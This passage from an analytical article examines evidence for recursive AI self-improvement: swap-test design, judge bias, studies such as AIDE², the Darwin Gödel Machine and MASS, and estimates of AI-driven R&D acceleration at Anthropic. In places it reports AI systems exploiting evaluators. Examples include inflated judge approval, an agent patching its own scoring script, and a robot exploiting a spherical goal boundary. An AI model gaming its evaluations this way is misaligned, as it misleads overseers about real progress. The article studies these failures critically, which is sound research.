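If the final evaluator's errors are unrelated to $b$, $\lambda = 0$ and the bias disappears. If the final evaluation uses the same judge in the same way as the loop, $\lambda = 1$. For example, if five accepted changes each raise the loop's bias by two points and $\lambda = 0.5$, the final test overstates the gain by five points.

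If we apply the equation to each improver in a swap test and subtract, the measured difference is the true difference plus $\lambda$ times the difference in bias between the two resulting agents. The bias cancels if both improvers exploit the judge equally. But an improver that has spent ten rounds learning which changes the judge accepts may well exploit it more, and a swap test with the same judge would count this as an improver gain. A shared evaluator is therefore especially risky when the claim is about the improver.

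Switching to another company's model as the judge may not help. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later. The share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. To estimate $\lambda$, we need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as an executable test of the property we care about or a panel of experts whose agreement we have measured.

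Executable tests can have loopholes too. In *Infinity Machine*, 39 runs beat the earlier result they built on, but in 8 of them some or all of the gain came from a fault in the scorer that the researchers later fixed. Researchers running a swap test should therefore rescore both agents after fixing such a fault, and check whether it also influenced which changes the improvers kept.

### Testing for compounding

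One swap test compares two improvers and gives one difference, so it can't show that the gain from one tested improver to the next is growing. We need at least three improvers to show that, tested from the same starting agents at the same budget. If the improvers from rounds zero, five and ten add 7, 9 and 15 fixes, the gain grows from two fixes to six.

Growth is also harder to detect than a single difference because it is calculated from the results of all three improvers, with the middle one counted twice, which triples the variance of the estimate. With the same standard deviation of five fixes, an 80% chance of detecting growth of four fixes would require about 75 unpaired runs of each improver, compared with 26 for a single difference of that size.

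Chen and colleagues ask for repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, along with the total cost and the exact quantity that is supposed to grow. A falling cost per improvement isn't enough on its own to show that the later improver is better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that it can come from reused equipment or easier tasks. Accelerating scores in an ordinary run aren't enough either, because a fixed improver also speeds up when it reaches a solver that is easier to improve.

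## What have experiments on the improver found?

Chen and colleagues read 114 studies that ran a self-improvement loop and reported what it achieved. Of these, 90 describe their own loops as recursive self-improvement, and 26 of those 90 claim a better improver. Of the 26, 23 report a comparison that bears on the claim, but only 4 ran a swap test at equal budget.

| Comparison reported | Studies | What it can show |
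|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical starts, equal budget | 4 | Whether the later improver is better |
| The same, but with no stated equal budget | 3 | The same, if the budgets were in fact similar |
| Full runs with a changing and a fixed improver | 7 | Whether letting the improver change helps |
| Other, such as freezing the evaluator or testing a rival method | 9 | Whether that component or method helps |
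| None | 3 | Nothing about the improver |

The researchers' own method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, and the remaining comparison gave mixed results. This is probably partly due to publication bias, since researchers are more likely to write up comparisons in which their method did better.

The counts involve judgment. An AI assistant proposed the first set of codes for every study. When a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, the two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of them. The assistant especially overcounted product tests, which test the final system on tasks that played no part in selection. It recorded such tests in 66% of the sampled studies, and the corrected figure was 41%.

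The counts in the table are more reliable, because another person coded the improver comparisons in all 43 relevant papers without seeing the earlier codes. The two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74. They agreed less often (72%, kappa 0.50) on whether a paper compared improvers at equal budget. Half of their 16 disagreements were only about whether a paper had stated that the budgets were equal.

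Chen and colleagues adopted the second coder's answers and then applied a stricter rule about identical starts. The rule excluded one of the 26 studies, SwarmRSI, from the swap tests because its later improver brought pieces of earlier solutions into the new tasks. Adding back SwarmRSI and the three studies with no stated equal budget raises the total from 4 to 8, still less than a third of the studies that claim a better improver.

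Better-known work shows a similar pattern. Eight of the 20 representative works from another survey claim a better improver, and only one of those eight, STOP, ran a swap test at equal budget.

### What did the four swap tests find?

STOP (2024), the oldest of the four, compared the original improver with the improver from each later iteration, using the same unseen tasks and the same initial solutions. The rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4 as the underlying model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This was early evidence that a language model could write a better version of its own improver. All three models are now long out of date, so the experiment can't show how often current models would succeed.

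MetaRSI, from September 2026, provides the clearest numbers. It tested the original improver on one copy of a released system and an updated improver on another. With the same budget and sealed test data, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. This design can support the claim that the updated improver is better, at least for that starting system.

Sivia is a system that learns to draw. In its swap test, the original updater and the learned updater revised the same skill using the same findings, and the learned one did better. Because the findings were fixed, the test does not measure any ability to collect more useful ones. Sivia's outputs are also open-ended, so the result depends on the grader.

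The fourth system, MASS, uses one model as agent, evaluator and improver. When the original model and the model one generation later each optimised workflows for the same tasks, the later model did better. However, one of the two outside judges was a model that had also written MASS's synthetic training tasks. MASS's final agent gained on tasks graded by judges, but its scores fell slightly on two benchmarks with executable tests, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. These scores measure the model as an agent, not as an improver, but they make it more plausible that the later model had partly learned to produce what judges score highly. The result would be more convincing if an executable test also showed that the later model was a better improver.

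MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS each compared two improvers, so they can't show compounding, which requires at least three. STOP tested the improver from every iteration, so its design could show whether gains grew. Two other studies also tested enough improvers but didn't state that the improvers had equal budgets. RSIFlow ran its improvers from rounds zero to four on the same initial agent, and Ishibashi and colleagues ran three successive improvers on the same starting model. If later improvers in these studies used more computing time than earlier ones, their advantage could grow without any improvement in method.

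### Can the discovered agent take over the research?

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of recursion so far, which they call the "ignition test". Chen and colleagues classify it as a swap test at equal budget, but they don't count it among the studies that claim a better improver, so it isn't one of the four above.

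The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to raise its score on a task, such as training a model to make better predictions. In the outer loop, a second research agent rewrites the first agent's code. The outer loop keeps a rewrite if it raises the inner agent's average grade on data that the inner agent can't see. The inner agent is therefore the solver and the outer agent the improver, although both do the same kind of work.

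The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. In two further complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the outer agent, which engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years as a research agent, stayed the same throughout the main run and never used any of the improvements it found. By the definition used here, the main run is iterated optimisation with a very capable improver.

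The run did produce a better product. Srikanth and colleagues tested the original agent, the agent from round 47, the final agent and the human-designed agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. In programming contests, the original agent scored 1,536, the round-47 agent 1,713, the final agent 1,790 and the human-designed agent 1,511. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four benchmarks.

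For the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues ran the outer loop three times with the round-47 agent as the improver and three times with the human-designed agent. All six runs lasted 50 steps and began with the round-47 agent in the inner loop. The runs with the round-47 agent as improver reached an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-designed agent reached 0.782. The main run, which had also continued from the round-47 agent with the human-designed improver, ended at 0.778.

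Srikanth and colleagues plot all six runs and the range for each improver. They say the final grades vary too much between runs to call either improver better. This seems right, because with three runs per improver, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about three standard deviations. The result is therefore consistent with either a modest improver gain or a modest loss.

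The average grade with the round-47 agent approached its final level after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed agent. If the inner agent was close to the best grade it could reach by this method, both improvers would end at the same level, and speed would be the better way to compare them. Srikanth and colleagues mention that improvement may be faster, but they don't claim it on the basis of three runs. To test it properly, they would need to choose a target grade in advance and count the steps each improver takes to reach it.

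The round-47 agent tied with the human-designed agent as an improver, although it had done better as a solver. It had beaten the human-designed agent clearly in programming contests, and by 0.730 to 0.708 in machine-learning competitions. The experiment gives no evidence that this advantage carried over to improving a research agent, even though that task also involves editing code to raise a score. The advantage may have carried over by an amount too small to detect. Still, we can't assume that a better solver is a better improver, even when the solver's job is research.

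One accepted change also affected how the agent was scored. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any one failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair and note that the agent could have exploited the fault instead. Chen and colleagues list it as a case in which the system compromised its own audit. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the patch improved the script but also changed how the final agent was scored on that task. Some of the rise in the grade could therefore come from fewer crashes. The four outside benchmarks avoid this problem, but the ignition test does not, because it used the run's own grade.

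### Freezing the improver in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one agent as the parent and usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of the failure and proposes an improvement, which the parent implements in its own code. o1 writes the proposals throughout the run, so only part of the improver can change.

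The system's creators compared the full version with one that had a frozen improver, in which the initial agent implemented every proposal, whichever agent it was editing. The best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, scored 0.50 in the full version and 0.39 in the frozen one. According to He, the creators attribute this gap to compounding.

The comparison can't support that claim, because it doesn't measure whether each improver's advantage over the previous one grows. It isn't strong evidence for a smaller claim either, because it compares only one run of each version. In 90% of He's simulations, described earlier, the full version ended between 0.37 and 0.65 and the frozen version between 0.31 and 0.59, so a gap of 0.11 between two single runs could easily arise by chance. The benchmark scores also include tasks that the system used to choose between agents, so selection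 may have inflated both scores.

The individual edits provide more data than the final scores. A typical edit in the full version repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change was +1.1 points over 39 edits in the full version and −0.7 points over 24 edits in the frozen version. If we treat the edits as independent, the difference of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so we can't tell whether edits from the changing improver were any better.

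The versions differ much more in how often an edit produces a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when the parent edited itself, compared with 33% when the initial agent did the editing. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the figures were 75% and 23%. The gap on SWE-bench widened during the runs, as the success rate for self-editing rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second, while the rate for the initial agent fell from 42% to 23%.

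A loop whose edits work more often has more agents to choose from, which could raise its best score even if the average working edit is no better. This advantage is limited because a success rate of 43% can grow by a factor of at most 2.3 before it reaches 100%.

The success rate may be higher because later agents are better at writing code that runs, or because each agent is suited to editing a codebase that matches its own tools. The fixed editor's decline as the agents changed fits the second explanation quite well. To test which explanation is right, an early and a late agent could each edit a copy of the same early agent. If the late agent does better there too, it has become a better editor in general. If the early agent does as well or better, the advantage probably comes from the match.

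A third version always edits the latest working agent, whether or not its score improved. The improver therefore changes in every successful round, but nothing selects for better agents. The score started at 0.20, and the best score in 80 rounds was 0.233. Under assumptions about how noisy the scores are, he estimates that the average edit added at most about half a point. If self-editing by itself made each agent much better at the next edit, we would expect this version to have improved more.

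Hyperagents, a later system from some of the same researchers, allows changes to the procedure that proposes edits, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. The Hyperagents paper also compares a changing improver with a frozen one, but it uses held-out tasks and more than one run of the loop. That is a stronger design for showing that the product got better and that letting the improver change helps. Another experiment moves the evolved improver to new tasks. This seems close to a swap test, but the agent that performs the tasks moves with the improver, so Chen and colleagues don't count the starting systems as identical. A better result on the new tasks could come from that agent instead of the improver.

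### Does the improver use the failure it sees?

The Darwin Gödel Machine often picks at random which of the parent's failures to show the improver, so its logs record a kind of intervention. This random choice has been used to test whether an edit is more likely to repair the failure that prompted it than to repair the parent's other failures.

The null hypothesis is that the choice of failure makes no difference. The failure shown is then exchangeable with the others, so swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of the results. Suppose the parent failed ten tasks and the edited agent now passes two of them. Under this hypothesis, the failure shown has a 2 in 10 chance of being one of those two. The idea comes from an experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück on whether mutations in bacteria respond to the condition that selects them.

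He combines the edits in a way that works like a series of fair bets. For edit $m$, let $y_m$ be 1 if it repaired the failure shown and 0 otherwise, and let $q_m$ be the share of all the parent's tested failures that it repaired. We start with one unit of money and multiply it after each edit by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y_m - q_m)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $q_m = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the money grows by a factor of 1.4 if the edit repaired the failure shown and shrinks to 0.9 of its value if it didn't. Under the null hypothesis the average factor is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. He averages the result over 20 sizes of bet. This remains valid even though the outcome of each round affects which agents and failures come later, which is a serious problem for most tests on self-improvement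 logs.

Of the 145 suitable edits in the logs, 12 repaired the failure shown, compared with 16.4 expected under the null hypothesis. The average bet ended with 0.15 units, so there was no sign that edits targeted the failures that prompted them. If seeing a failure had raised its chance of repair by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, a simpler version of the test would have detected the effect 96% of the time.

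This doesn't show that the failures were useless to the improver. The instructions to o1 ask for improvements that aren't specific to the failed task, and an edit that helps equally with every failure would pass unnoticed. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it. A search for effects on other failures in the same programming language or software project also found none.

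The test checks whether one round's results affect the next edit. A positive result would have shown that the improver uses those results, but not that it gets better at using them. The negative result still makes it less likely that the scores rose because each agent learned from a particular mistake and corrected it.

### When feedback does direct the edit

He also ran two controlled studies with small language models, in which the editor received the failure directly. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered 180 questions by following a page of written instructions. The same model, acting as the editor, then received one of its failures and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions fixed that failure in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

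The edits were therefore directed, but on average they lowered the score by 19 points. They corrected 28% of the 37 answers that the model had got wrong (about 10) and spoiled 31% of the 143 it had got right (about 44). Much of the loss came from rewriting a line that limited the length of answers and set their format. Scoring more leniently and allowing longer answers recovered about half of the loss, but the average edit still lowered the score.

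When He planted three wrong rules in the instructions, two of which the model followed, edits made with feedback raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Without feedback, the score fell by 12.4 points, so the gain didn't come just from the chance to rewrite bad instructions. Feedback seems to help most when many failures have one cause that the editor can remove.

The second study used an analysis plan that He wrote before collecting the data. It intervened directly on what the improver reads by showing the editor, for each target failure, either the target itself, another failure from the same category or a failure from a different category. Seeing the target instead of another failure from its category made Qwen3-4B 20 percentage points more likely to repair it (confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). The difference was 6.7 points for another small model, Phi-4-mini, which could be chance,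 and −0.8 points for an agent that writes programs with a library of helper code.

The study also scored every edited agent on questions that had not been used for editing or selection. When the starting instructions had no planted errors, Qwen3-4B's edits lowered this score by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average. When they had a planted error, the edits raised it by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Limiting the editor to the arithmetic instructions helped it fix a planted arithmetic rule, even when the failure it had seen came from another category. It still repaired 65% of the held-out failures that the rule caused.

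He then ran loops of eight edits and compared them with GEPA, a method that evolves written instructions, at a matched budget. The average final scores on unused questions were similar. In both studies, the editing model's weights stay the same throughout, and no comparison tests whether it becomes a better editor. The studies can therefore show that rounds influence one another and, in some settings, that the product improves, but they can't support a claim about improver gain.

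### Revisions followed by progress

Organon, the scientific discovery agent described earlier, can revise nearly everything about itself, including the tools it uses to diagnose its own problems, but the official evaluator and the total number of attempts stay fixed. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 21 computational tasks. It beat rival search systems on all ten programming contests in one benchmark, and its average held-out performance was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, a system that can revise only certain parts of its search. It also wrote the fastest GPU code on three of four workloads.

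These results support the claim that Organon produces better programs than the rival systems. They don't isolate the effect of its self-revisions, because Organon and EvoX differ in many other ways. For one contest, Ahmed and colleagues plot the score over time and mark when the agent revised its search, but the timing can't establish that a revision caused the progress that followed it.

Organon checks its own progress before deciding whether to revise, so its revisions may tend to come after poor results, when some recovery is likely anyway. Suppose that every stretch of search has a 30% chance of progress, whatever method the agent uses, and that the agent makes a useless revision after any two stretches without progress. Progress will then immediately follow 30% of these revisions, although there was none in the two stretches before. If we looked only at the revisions followed by progress,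 they would all seem to have worked.

Organon is unusually well suited to a better test because its software can withdraw a revision while keeping the population of programs and the full history. An experimenter could copy a run just before a revision, let one copy adopt it and the other continue without it, and give both the same number of attempts. Repeating this over many revisions would show whether the revisions help. The experimenter could also run a swap test by giving an early and a late version of the whole agent the same population, history and number of attempts.

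### Accepted changes that achieve nothing

A robotics project by Jiaming Wang shows that a self-improvement loop can accept many changes and still fail at its task. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the loop tried to discover new skills for a robot, and it kept a change only if the change passed replays of earlier situations, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Many changes passed, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. One test used a spherical boundary to determine whether the robot had reached its goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere.

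Earlier rounds may well have influenced later ones, because later rounds could use the accepted skills. The project measured performance across rounds, which could have revealed cumulative gains in the product, but the target task showed no sign of them. The project didn't compare an earlier improver with a later one, so we can't tell whether the improver got better, got worse or stayed the same. The human repairs mentioned earlier would also have made it hard to credit the loop with any success.

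Smaller versions of this problem are common. In 24 of the 114 studies in the census, the researchers' own results show that gains made during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks that guided its changes, a gain of 42.4 points. It gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks.

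In a frozen-improver comparison with equal budgets, ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms, did better when the procedure that produces its training data could change than when that procedure stayed fixed after round one. But its average gain on seven outside benchmarks fell from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, and scores on three of the benchmarks dropped in the last round. Harder remaining errors could explain why the gains shrank even though changing the procedure helped. A swap test starting from the original system would show whether the improver was still getting better.

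## How strong must the influence be, and do AI laboratories show it?

ECG-RSI gained less in each round, even though letting part of its improver change helped. Earlier rounds can make an improver better, but not by enough to keep a loop going, so the strength of the influence matters as well as whether it exists.

Suppose one extra unit of gain in a round causes $r$ extra units in the next round, which cause $r^2$ in the round after, and so on. If $r = 0.5$, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The loop is still recursive if the later gains come from a better improver, but the effect dies out. If $r = 1$, every later round gains one more unit than it otherwise would. If $r = 1.1$, the tenth round afterwards gains an extra 2.6 units and the fiftieth an extra 117. The ratio $r$ corresponds to $k$ in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

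The reset test gives $r$ for the small loops. In loop A, removing 0.1 of error in round one lowers the gain in round two from 0.1 to 0.09, so $r = -0.1$. In loop C, the same reduction raises the gain in round two from 0.1 to 0.171, so $r = 0.71$. But if we measure progress as the percentage reduction in error, loop C's head start doubles each round. Anyone who claims that $r$ is above or below 1 therefore needs to state the scale.

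### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies this idea to a whole research organisation, including its people, models, computers and testing procedures. He measures capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale, with prices and the required quality held constant. His reproduction number depends on three quantities:

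- The gain, $a$, is how much a rise in capability would increase the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The closure, $\chi$, is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, integration and training.
- The hardening, $\sigma$, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises.

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a better model could raise research productivity by 8%, that half of this benefit gets through, and that the next improvements are 5% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 4/5, or 0.8. If better testing procedures let three-quarters of the benefit through, the number rises to 6/5, or 1.2, and the laboratory crosses the threshold with no change in its models' capability.

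This ratio plays the same role as $r$. A small lead in capability produces further gains at a rate proportional to $\chi a$, while hardening reduces the lead at a rate proportional to $\sigma$. Each unit of lead therefore produces $\chi a/\sigma$ further units before it disappears.

The speed of research multiplies both rates, so it cancels out of the formula. In Burtsev's basic model, a laboratory that hires more people or buys more computing power can make faster progress without changing its reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that the number exceeds 1.

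Slow progress is weak evidence that an organisation is below the threshold, because improvements take time to feed back into research. Burtsev shows that with a delay of $\tau$, a lead can't grow faster than $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{AI})/\tau$, however fast the research. With a reproduction number $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. If hardening alone would wear a lead away at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, doubling takes about nine years.

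A reproduction number below 1 can still speed up progress substantially. Burtsev simulates how long AI takes to reach two levels of capability, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Without feedback, it reaches the first in 24 years and the second in 96. In one scenario with feedback, the reproduction number never exceeds about 0.18, yet the times fall to 21 and 74 years. In another, it peaks at about 1.06 and drops back below 1 well before AI reaches the first level, and the times fall to 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose the values for gain, closure and hardening to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and says that existing evidence doesn't determine them, so these times aren't forecasts.

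Studying one laboratory at a time can also be misleading. Suppose an extra unit of capability at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 further units at that laboratory and, through shared methods and staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory on its own would have a reproduction number of 0.7, but across both, each unit produces 1.1. Burtsev proves a general version of this result for any number of laboratories, if we ignore the delay.

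### An economic estimate

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a similar threshold from economic models of research. They ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computing to train a model of the same capability. Let $\dot{A}$ be how fast $A$ improves, and $C$ the capability of the models. Their condition is

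$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity caused by a 1% rise in the second. The first term covers the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. The product covers the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models that speed up research.

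Suppose the first term is 0.4, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below the required 1. In Burtsev's terms, the hardening is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the feedback is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the reproduction number is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The total and the reproduction number cross 1 under the same conditions.

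Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real laboratories using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a reproduction number of about 0.6, which means each improvement would eventually lead to 2.5 times its own size in total progress. On this estimate, the feedback is substantial but not self-sustaining. They say it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

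The 9% is uncertain because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Several other inputs are almost as uncertain. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process include 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI models for research, and they ask the companies to publish it.

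Passing the threshold might also bring only what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each use 50 units of computing, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55. A second tenfold cut reduces the total only to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50.

None of this requires AI to do all the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor without any human intervention. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation from self-sustaining acceleration. Progress could slow in a fully automated laboratory if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, and it could sustain its own acceleration while people still did part of the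 work.

### What Anthropic's index measures

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

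Anthropic's models made these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the model that rated August's records gave higher ratings for the same work than the one that rated February's, that difference would account for some of the rise.

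Even with perfect ratings, we couldn't work out AI's effect on research speed from the index, because it measures how people and AI divide the work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If that 26% consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done, research would be no faster. Help with the other 74% could increase the speed in either case. Similarly, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that merging more code needn't speed up research by the same amount, because a company may test many more ideas and find good ones about as often as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

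### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its research have stayed below a factor of two. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. In September the company again reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

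METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a later and higher figure. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they consider anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible.

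The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement.

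METR also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80%. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate, that share would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR describes the share as very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. According to Infobae, staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people working with AI assistance.

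Other researchers can't check the 80% figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

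METR's figure is later than Anthropic's and includes unreleased models, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But METR also read the private August report and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

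Even if we confirmed that AI had doubled a laboratory's research productivity, we wouldn't know whether the reproduction number is above 1 without knowing how much AI progress the doubling took. If it took five points on the Epoch index, each point raised productivity by about 15%, which is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, but if it took ten, the increase per point was only 7%.

Progress per year also differs from progress per unit of work. Sunehag points out that AI progress can speed up, even as comparable improvements need more and more total work, because machines take over work from people and do far more of it. By his definition, a laboratory could therefore double its speed without any recursive gain.

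### Why use and progress can rise together

More computing power, more staff and better shared methods can each raise both AI use and progress. Suppose a laboratory doubles its computing power, which lets it run twice as many AI agents and experiments, and its progress rises from 10 points a year to 14. If it would have reached 13 with the doubled computing power but last year's agents, then better AI accounts for only one of the four extra points, even though use and progress rose together. The computing power is a common cause of both, like the base model that made the gains in separate rounds dependent. Progress also increases use directly, since people give more work to a better model.

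If we subtracted other laboratories' acceleration from Anthropic's to remove such influences, we would also remove some of the effect we want to measure, because the other laboratories use AI for research too and methods spread between laboratories.

Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a feedback loop, and it can be strong. But it isn't evidence that the models have become better at research, just as buying more steps doesn't make loop A a better improver.

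Following individuals over time removes some of these problems. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Constant differences between employees can't explain this, but other changes that happened at the same time could. An employee may adopt a tool when they start a project that suits it, or when the whole company gets more computing power. The reported gains were also in code, sales and contracts, which are several causal steps away from a more capable successor.

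Wilmers and colleagues provide some evidence about closure. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If people can't check the extra output, much of it may never improve the next model.

### Experiments a laboratory could run

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, but the answers are unreliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and individual speedups don't produce an equal speedup for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

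A randomised trial that METR ran with tools from early 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date and the trial didn't take place in an AI laboratory, so the 19% is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, though the same method would work there.

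A laboratory could randomly assign its newest model to some research projects and the previous model to others, with the same staff and computing budget for each. It should measure tested improvements to training, such as the reduction in computing needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose the newer model scores four points higher on the Epoch index and its projects achieve 30% more. That is about 7% per point, compounded. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have to achieve 75% more.

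The trial would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the standard deviation of the results is half their average. Randomising smaller tasks within each project, as METR did with its developers, would reduce the number of projects needed. Teams with the older model might copy code from teams with the newer one, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

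A staggered release would be easier to accept, since every team eventually gets the new model. The laboratory randomizes the order, because teams that volunteer to go first may have the work best suited to the model. It then compares teams that have the model with teams still waiting in the same week. Extra computing power or a new method that reaches every team that week affects both groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison. This design measures only short-term effects, which may disappear or grow by the time a successor model is ready.

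Researchers could measure more of the loop by running matched projects, in which an old and a new AI model each try to improve the same procedure for training a small model, with the same people and budget. This would be a swap test at the scale of a research project. The ignition test was a small, inconclusive version without human researchers.

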